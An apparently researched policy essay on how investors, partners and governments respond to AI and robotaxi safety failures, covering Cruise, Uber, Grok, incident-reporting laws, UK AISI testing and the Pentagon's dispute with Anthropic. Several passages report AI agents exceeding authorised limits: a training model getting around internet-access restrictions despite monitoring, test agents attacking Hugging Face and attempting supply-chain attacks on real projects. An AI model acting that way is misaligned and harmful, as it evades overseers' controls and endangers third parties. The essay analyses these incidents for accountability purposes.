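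Finally, the partner should state the conditions under which it would return. When California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, in October 2023, it also told the company how to apply for reinstatement, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The state set no date and kept the final decision for itself. That is reasonable for a regulator, but a customer could be more specific, for example by promising to return once an outside tester has confirmed the repairs and six months have passed without an unreported incident.

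### General Motors and Cruise

The suspension followed an accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, failed to detect that she was underneath it, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The staff who briefed officials that day generally didn't mention it. They planned to play the full video and answer any questions, but at three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. A partner reporting a danger should therefore describe it in words.

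The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported the firm's conclusion that nobody at Cruise had intentionally misled regulators, and that poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude were to blame. But the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors (GM), which owned most of Cruise, and it did not interview the regulators. The firm's report came out in January 2024. That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving federal investigators a false record with intent to impede or influence them. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year safety compliance programme, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District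 of California. A partner who relied on the law firm's report would have thought better of Cruise than its later admission justified.

GM kept funding Cruise for fourteen months after the accident. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Fortune (2024) reported. Its founder left, and the company cut a quarter of its staff. In May 2024, after a $1 billion budget cut, Cruise resumed testing in Arizona with human safety drivers, according to Fortune's *GM-owned robot taxis will be on the roads again* (2024). GM invested another $850 million that June while considering outside investors, according to IoT World Today's *GM Invests $850M Into Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Company*. In September, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and required a corrective plan and quarterly meetings.

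On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. Mathews (2024) wrote in Fortune that this was a surprise because GM executives had insisted for more than a year that they were committed to Cruise. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It did not give safety as a reason. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*.

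GM could close the business because it owned about 90% of Cruise and had agreed to buy most of the rest. No outside shareholder of Anthropic or OpenAI has that power. By February, Cruise was cutting about 1,000 jobs, almost half its workforce, and its chief safety officer was leaving, according to Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise to Slash 1,000 Jobs as Robotaxi Service Shutters* (2025). Because Cruise had stopped running robotaxis, losing its safety chief mattered less than it would for a developer still running its systems.

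Other companies kept working on self-driving cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was already expanding to new cities, and GM itself soon returned to the technology. NDTV Profit's *GM Is Getting Back Into Self-Driving Cars With 2028 Cadillac SUV* reported that GM had rehired some Cruise staff to work on privately owned cars. In October 2026, GM still planned to launch a system in 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road, according to Broadband Breakfast's *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026).

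GM's exit is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a funder leaves over safety. GM might have left even without the accident. Ford had disbanded its own self-driving venture, Argo AI, two years earlier because it saw no early path to profit. The safety changes came while GM was still paying, and regulators had demanded several of them. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how many of them GM asked for.

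### Toyota, Uber and Aurora

Toyota invested more in Uber after a worse accident. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), federal investigators at the NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking during self-driving, and Uber's software would not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put a second employee in its test cars.

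The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown drivers using their phones.

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. The tests were still on hold on August 28, when Toyota (2018) announced that it was investing $500 million in Uber. The companies planned to build minivans in which Uber's system would drive and Toyota's would independently monitor the road.

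Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, with these changes:

- Each car carried two trained employees, and a camera sounded a chime if the one at the wheel looked away for several seconds.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer held back from braking in an emergency.
- The cars drove at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.
- A new safety department worked independently of the engineers, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

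Uber also simulated the crash with newer software and reported that the car would have braked in time. The following April, Toyota and its supplier Denso agreed to invest $667 million in the self-driving unit, and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $333 million. The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion. Toyota offered up to $300 million more towards costs.

Toyota may have helped Uber to improve by staying engaged and bringing a second safety system, but it may equally have made its larger investment because Uber had already improved. The investigators trace the reorganisation to an internal assessment and an outside review, and they had been raising safety problems with Uber themselves. Uber also had ample reason to change after a death and a suspension, regardless of what Toyota did.

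On December 7, 2020, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. The deal valued the unit at $4 billion, according to Reuters figures in Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). That was 45% below the valuation Toyota and its partners had accepted. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora in exchange for a 26% stake. Chapman and Hull's *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020) reported that the figure rises to 40% when the shares of the unit's staff and investors are included. According to Transport Topics, Uber was downsizing because the pandemic had hit its revenue, so we can't infer much about safety from this sale either.

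Aurora (2020) praised the unit's "strong safety culture", but it was announcing its purchase of the unit and had reason to be favorable. In May 2019 the unit had told investigators that its new safety management system would take four to five years to put fully in place. Uber sold the unit nineteen months later. The engineers and technology went to Aurora, which was running driverless trucks between Fort Worth and El Paso by October 2025.

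Both companies tightened their procedures, although one funder eventually left and the other invested more. Accident rates can't show which choice was better, because Cruise closed and Uber's cars drove slowly around a single loop for at least the first year. A fair test would compare many similar developers, some of which had lost a funder for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

### Who bought FTX's stake in Anthropic

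Anthropic lost FTX as an investor after the cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX had paid $500 million for non-voting shares in Anthropic. Its administrators later sold them to raise money for FTX's customers and other creditors, not in response to any safety failure. The bankruptcy court approved the sale in February 2024, when the stake was about 7.8% of Anthropic, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

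FTX's administrators sold most of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, according to court documents described in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. A company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, bought more than half, for nearly $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street bought almost $100 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity, an American investment company, bought about $44 million worth.

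The sale did not change Anthropic's cash, and a state-backed fund replaced FTX, a bankrupt exchange, as a shareholder. FTX's administrators had to seek a good price for creditors, but an investor leaving over safety could accept less from a buyer who promised to press the developer on it. The choice of buyer would matter more if the shares carried votes. FTX also sold when demand for AI shares was strong. A well-informed holder selling just after a serious failure might find far fewer buyers.

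### Reasons that don't depend on changing the developer

If other investors would quickly replace a small shareholder, leaving will probably change nothing at the developer. There are still moral arguments for leaving.

One argument for leaving concerns complicity. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that each airman who bombed Dresden in 1945 is accountable because he deliberately took part, even though there were so many planes that no single crew made much difference. On that view, an investor is still accountable even if someone else would have supplied the money. The comparison is imperfect, because the crews intended the destruction and OpenAI's investors did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. It is closer after a failure, when a partner that renews its support knows what it may be helping to cause.

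Bernard Williams made a related argument about integrity in 1973. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought George could rightly refuse, because a theory that treats his deepest commitments as one more factor to weigh takes away what makes his life his own. Critics answer that George keeps his conscience clean while other people suffer the consequences. His example also suits an individual investor or a small foundation better than a pension fund, whose members won't share one set of commitments.

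An investor may also object to profiting from a risk imposed on people who never agreed to it. Selling shares that have risen doesn't resolve this, because the seller keeps the profit. The investor should give the gain away, perhaps to organisations that test AI systems or help victims, and can keep the shares until it needs cash to donate.

An investor might also consider what rule it would want every investor to follow. Suppose a developer needs $5 billion, and ten funds could each provide $1 billion. If all ten are willing, each can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing. But if six refuse, the developer can't raise the money. A fund might therefore refuse because it wants funds in general to refuse, even if it expects to be alone. However, only careful funds are likely to adopt such a rule, and if there are fewer than six of them, the developer still gets its money and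 ends up with only careless owners.

### Jaan Tallinn's defence of investing

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and gives large sums to AI safety work. Critics have often asked why someone so worried about AI would invest in it. In an online exchange, he said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. He argued that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would probably have started with ordinary venture capital. His giving rises and falls with his wealth, and he thinks it is needed most if AI advances quickly.

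But he conceded that the criticism is fair if one judges a policy for everyone in his position rather than one person's choice. He linked this to functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubted that people are similar enough for this to work. His doubt doesn't affect the argument about the ten funds, because that argument concerns what each fund ought to do and doesn't assume that one fund's choice influences the others.

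Dai declined because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger, and because he worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour.

Tallinn admitted two weaknesses in his position. Much of his wealth was hard to sell, so the money for safety might arrive too late if dangerous AI came soon. Anthropic's listing should make its shares easier to sell. He also thought it plausible, though unclear, that having investors known for their concern about safety had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. If it did, venture capitalists could have replaced his money but not his reputation. His defence is therefore stronger for the investment than for the endorsement that came with it. As a partial remedy, one critic suggested that such investors publish their concerns about a company before they invest.

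### The duty not to walk away

Leaving can also wrong people. If a director who could have delayed a dangerous release resigns on principle, and her successor votes to approve it, the people harmed could fairly complain that she put her own conscience ahead of their safety. An evaluator who stops testing a model that hospitals use could fairly face the same complaint.

This duty to stay is only as strong as the partner's influence over the developer. A partner that claims to protect the public by staying should be able to name something the developer did differently in the past year because of that influence. If it can't, it would give up little by leaving. The duty also ends if staying means hiding a danger from the people exposed to it.

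### Whether a public exit would start anything

People who favour a dramatic exit hope it would make the public and other partners take notice. Some go further and want a leading developer to shut itself down and announce that nobody knows how to make the technology safe. Sceptics reply that most people would think the developer was closing because it was losing money and was using safety as an excuse.

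The closest recent test involved an employee. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares were due. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *最安全的AI公司，也守不住安全承诺* (2026) reports that his post had more than 147 million views within a week. *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), an AFP report in The Standard, says that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% over the next decade.

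Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year* (2026). Coxon may have hastened this, but Amodei and more than 1,000 other people in the industry had already called in July for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI had paused training for two weeks in August, and members of Congress from both parties wanted new safeguards after the summer's hacking incidents.

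Earlier resignations seem to have achieved less. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes several from February, including Mrinank Sharma's. Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" but didn't say exactly why he was leaving. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing models whose risks it couldn't control. Coxon's accusation was more specific, a colleague backed it up, and the public had just seen AI agents break into real companies.

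Coxon also gave up a potential fortune, which made him easier to believe. Suppose observers think there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious danger. A partner who would lose heavily by leaving has a 30% chance of leaving if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. If it leaves, observers should raise their estimate to 60%. Now suppose leaving would save the partner money, so it has a 25% chance of leaving even if there is no danger. Its departure should raise their estimate only to about 23%. GM's exit from Cruise was of this kind, since it saved more than $1 billion a year, and GM's shares rose about 3% after the announcement.

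A wider withdrawal also needs other partners who are nearly ready to leave. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much this matters with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, until all 100 have joined. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the riot stops with the first person. AI developers' partners have similar gaps in their readiness to leave. Index funds will hold the shares almost regardless, and Amazon and Google would lose heavily by leaving Anthropic. Ten weeks after Coxon resigned, investors still rushed to buy Anthropic's shares.

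To have more effect by leaving, a partner would need to know something outsiders don't, lose a lot by leaving, and give a reason others can check. It should not sell a rival model, because that would make its motives suspect. Its audience would also need a way to act, such as passing a bill or invoking a clause that lets customers cancel. A director, a major lender or an evaluator who has read the incident records could meet these tests. But they would give up some of the best access any outsider has, and they can leave only once. Before announcing anything, they should check with a lawyer which evidence they may publish, because the developer will dispute their account and reporters will ask for proof the same day.

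## What governments can do as regulators, testers and customers

After a serious failure, a regulator can cooperate with the developer, order changes, impose penalties or suspend its permission to operate, as California did with Cruise. A regulator cannot simply stop dealing with a developer, as a customer can, because the developer would then carry on without supervision unless it was also ordered to stop. Governments are also customers, who can stop buying a developer's AI systems, and testers, who can lose access to them.

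### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed arranging a regulator's tools in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base, where most cases should end. The next levels are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of a licence, with permanent loss of the licence at the tip. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company won't cooperate, and comes back down when it does.

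Part of the reasoning comes from game theory. A company that will deal with the same regulator for years does best by cooperating, provided the regulator reliably punishes evasion and forgives a company that reforms. The other part is that many managers want to obey the law, and a regulator that starts with punishment may teach them to resist.

The middle steps matter because a regulator with only one drastic sanction will seldom use it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer saves $50 million a year by skimping on monitoring. Its regulator can only shut it down, which would cost the developer $5 billion. Hospitals and banks depend on the developer, so everyone puts the chance of a shutdown at 0.5%. The developer's expected loss is therefore $25 million, less than it saves by skimping. If the regulator could also impose a $100 million fine, and would do so 80% of the time, the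 expected loss from the fine alone would be $80 million, and the developer would do better to pay for the monitoring.

The evidence for the pyramid is encouraging but patchy. In a 1994 study of 129 Australian nursing homes, Toni Makkai and Braithwaite found that compliance improved where inspectors made their disapproval clear but treated managers with respect, and got worse where inspectors were lenient or contemptuous. Penalties can work too. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff found in 2005 that US workplace inspections that ended in a fine cut injuries by about 19% between 1979 and 1985, though the effect had almost vanished by the 1990s.

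Other research suggests that regulators find the pyramid hard to use. Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk reported in 2009 that Dutch food safety inspectors disagreed about when to be tough, and that businesses saw the inspectors as more coercive than they meant to be, which matters because a company can't respond sensibly to signals it misreads. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that starting at the bottom of the pyramid is a mistake when the risk is catastrophic, or when the regulator and the company meet too rarely to learn from each other.

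Both objections apply to AI, where a company may release a new model before a regulator has finished corresponding with it about the last one. Persuasion seems a reasonable first response to late paperwork or a weak risk assessment. But if a test has let agents reach the live internet, a regulator should stop the test before discussing how it might resume.

### How the FAA came to depend on Boeing

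A regulator at the base of the pyramid relies heavily on what the company tells it. The FAA has far too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know. Congressional investigators later found that the FAA had left Boeing to assess MCAS, and that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had failed to pass on what they knew. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had faced undue pressure.

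Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that an unrepaired MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, two days after China did.

From then on, the FAA used the stronger measures in the upper part of the pyramid. It kept the MAX grounded for 20 months and took over the final sign-off of each new aircraft. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 a month. In the autumn of 2025, it raised the cap to 42 and let Boeing sign off some aircraft again. The FAA had these powers all along, but it had delegated so much of the checking that it didn't know it needed to use them.

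Ayres and Braithwaite foresaw that cooperation could lead to regulatory capture. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations. Outside evaluators could fill that seat in AI, where developers' knowledge advantage over regulators is probably larger than Boeing's was. A government would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a developer has left something out.

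### What governments obtained over Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking the chatbot to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children. X did not restrict the feature until January 8, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. By then, campaigners estimated, Grok had made about three million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children, as El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) reported. The misuse was clearly foreseeable, and several governments responded in different ways.

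| Government | What it did | What followed | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on January 10 | A written commitment from X, and limits on some features | Grok back on conditions |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January | Security and preventive measures | Grok back, with monitoring |
| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation of X on January 12 | Limits on Grok, and a repair to X's age checks | No finding and no fine |
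| European Union | Opened an investigation of X on January 26 | No published commitment from X about Grok | No decision |

Indonesia restored access to Grok after three weeks, on terms that had most of the features of a good condition. A senior official, Alexander Sabar, called X's commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to AsiaOne's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*. He said officials would test X's measures themselves and suspend Grok again if they found further violations, as The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision* reported. The Philippines also blocked Grok and then let it return, according to Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk’s Grok under ‘conditional’ approval*.

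Nobody can say for certain which government got X to act. The company told Ofcom, the British media regulator, that it had stopped the Grok account making intimate images of people, and Ofcom (2026) welcomed this on January 15. By then Indonesia had been blocking X for five days and Britain had been investigating it for three, with angry press coverage throughout. The fix was also incomplete, since Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users told it that the people in them had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). This supports Indonesia's decision to check X's promise for itself.

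Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to make internet providers block a site, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Nine months into the case, it had done neither. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. In October Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. This is how the base of the pyramid should work, and children are better protected as a result. But a company has less reason to look for faults itself if it expects to avoid a finding by fixing whatever the regulator spots.

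British law also has a gap. Ofcom can investigate what appears on X, but said it could not investigate the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app. It talked to the company anyway, and says that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) blocked the app from making images of real people in revealing clothes and later stopped users in Britain from making or viewing pornography with it. Cooperation therefore led to changes that Ofcom could not get through the law, but the company could presumably reverse them without breaking the law that Ofcom enforces.

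The European Commission, however, judged X's January repairs inadequate, and a spokesman said X had to eliminate the images, not just limit them. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), they must also send the Commission a special assessment before launching a feature like Grok. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item".

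The maximum fine is 6% of turnover, but ten months later the Commission had not reached a decision. In an earlier case, the Commission began investigating X's advertising records and paid verification badges, among other things, in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later. It approved X's compliance plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). A European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether a new ban was the best answer when the Commission had not yet enforced the existing rules.

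Investors and the US military kept working with xAI. On January 6, while the images were still spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from backers including Nvidia and Fidelity. On January 12, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's networks. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February. None of these partners is known to have attached conditions to its support.

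The blocks were probably the most effective response for the effort involved. Governments imposed them within days, X lost users immediately, and Indonesia could offer to lift its block in exchange for changes. A block is easier to impose on a chatbot people use for fun than on one a hospital uses to manage its records.

### Orders, promises and lawsuits in the United States

The US government has also used orders. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models on national security grounds, and later lifted the restrictions, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that on September 1 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side".

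The government issued an order and then granted relief, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, and the process was much faster than anything in Brussels. However, being on the right side isn't a safety standard. A partner trying to learn from the episode would want to know what danger the government saw and how it determined that the danger had passed. Lutnick explained neither in his remarks.

The White House relied on persuasion for the industry as a whole. In late September, the heads of several technology companies met President Trump and then agreed to a voluntary code to strengthen their companies' internal controls and model testing. The code is not legally binding, and Trump still opposes regulation he thinks would slow the industry, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

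The same article gives a reason to doubt that internal controls are enough. David Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, resigned and wrote that a model in training had got around limits on internet access after the company's summer repairs. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to stop the model automatically. A code that asks companies to improve such systems is worth having, but someone outside the company needs to check the systems.

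State governments have escalated further, to lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot had encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. California sued in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, seeking a court order to change how OpenAI works.

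A state that sues can demand documents and have a court enforce the result, which it can't do through persuasion. Lawsuits also give voluntary promises some force, since a company that publicly promises a precaution and then skips it may have deceived its customers. But a case can last for years, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models in dispute several times before a judge rules on them. A company facing ten lawsuits also has a strong reason to let its lawyers decide what it discloses.

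### Duties to report incidents

Regulators need to know about a failure before they can decide how to respond. California and the EU now require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and New York's reporting requirement takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Start | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
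| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

How a law defines an incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. California's law covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but this excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began inside a hacking test, so lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI had to report it. The European code expressly covers serious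 cybersecurity breaches, which developers should report within five days.

All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly can still meet every one. A 72-hour rule would not have shortened the eleven days OpenAI took to notice its agents in July.

The American penalties are also very small. For a developer with revenue of $60 billion a year, the European maximum would be $1.8 billion, while California's would be $1 million, less than ten minutes' revenue. A fine that small won't make hiding a failure cost more than reporting it. The reporting law might still help indirectly, because investors and customers can require compliance in their own contracts and attach consequences large enough to matter.

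### What the UK institute learned, and what it cannot compel

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models, usually before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In August Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that no other country outside the US had access to almost every leading Western model, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

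AISI kept testing OpenAI's models after the July incident and found evidence that was not in OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described the new model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On September 28, AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Both statements can be true because the two organisations ran different tests, so a customer about to give Astra access to its code would want to read both.

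In a December 1 result, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of Zero Energy, a company network simulated by AISI, in all 12 attempts. AISI had spent five months building the network with no deliberate way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, failed every time.

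The test was limited because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Cooperation with OpenAI had given the government a warning it could pass on to every business in the country.

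AISI had an accident of its own that summer, when agents in one of its hacking tests took unauthorised action on the live internet between July 25 and 28. The institute counted 19 instances across 122 attempts, according to passages from its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the worst one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model opened an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as part of an attempted supply-chain attack on a real project. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI published that account itself, but government testers evidently need outside scrutiny too.

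In September AISI lost access to new models from the leading American developers after the White House asked them to withhold the models until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The developers could comply because British law gave AISI no right to the models. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). That month AISI also relayed Anthropic's statement that nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

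AISI can't compel developers to disclose incidents either, or to act on what it finds. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes this point and counts ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a release. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published its December results. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. That may well be a good answer, but if AISI had disagreed, it could only have said so.

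According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), British ministers proposed a clause in October that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Enforcing it would be difficult because Britain has no major developer of its own and its strongest leverage is access to its market. A legal right to test would still help, because a developer asked by Washington to shut AISI out would have to break British law to comply. Such a right might also have made September's request harder to make.

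### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The best-documented case of a government leaving a developer in 2026 did not involve a safety failure. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

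On February 27, 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and contractors could no longer use Claude on Pentagon work.

The government's argument was about reliability. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon feared that the model might refuse a task during an operation, or that the company might alter it to prevent uses it disliked. This concern is serious, because an army needs to know what its equipment will do, and decisions about lawful military action belong to elected governments more than to a software supplier. Anthropic could reply that it had stated both limits openly and that a customer who disliked them could buy something else.

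Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation made under a statute that requires a risk of sabotage by an "adversary". She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a statute that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training a model to have restrictions counts as manipulation.

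The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

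Cancelling Anthropic's contract would have cost the company at most $200 million, but the Pentagon also declared it a risk, which forced other businesses to choose between Claude and part of their military work. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year. Rivals took Anthropic's place at once. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the February announcement. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it had accepted the wording about lawful use that Anthropic refused.

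Reuters reported in early March that several of Anthropic's investors were also pressing for a truce, and that some were frustrated with Dario Amodei for antagonising officials. The investors had money at stake and may have been right about his diplomacy. But the truce on offer would have required Anthropic to give up the two limits, so pressure from inside a company can make it less cautious as easily as more cautious.

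Anthropic survived the dispute comfortably. Its app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend, and it held its record share sale nine months later. A smaller developer, or one that relied on government work, might have given in.

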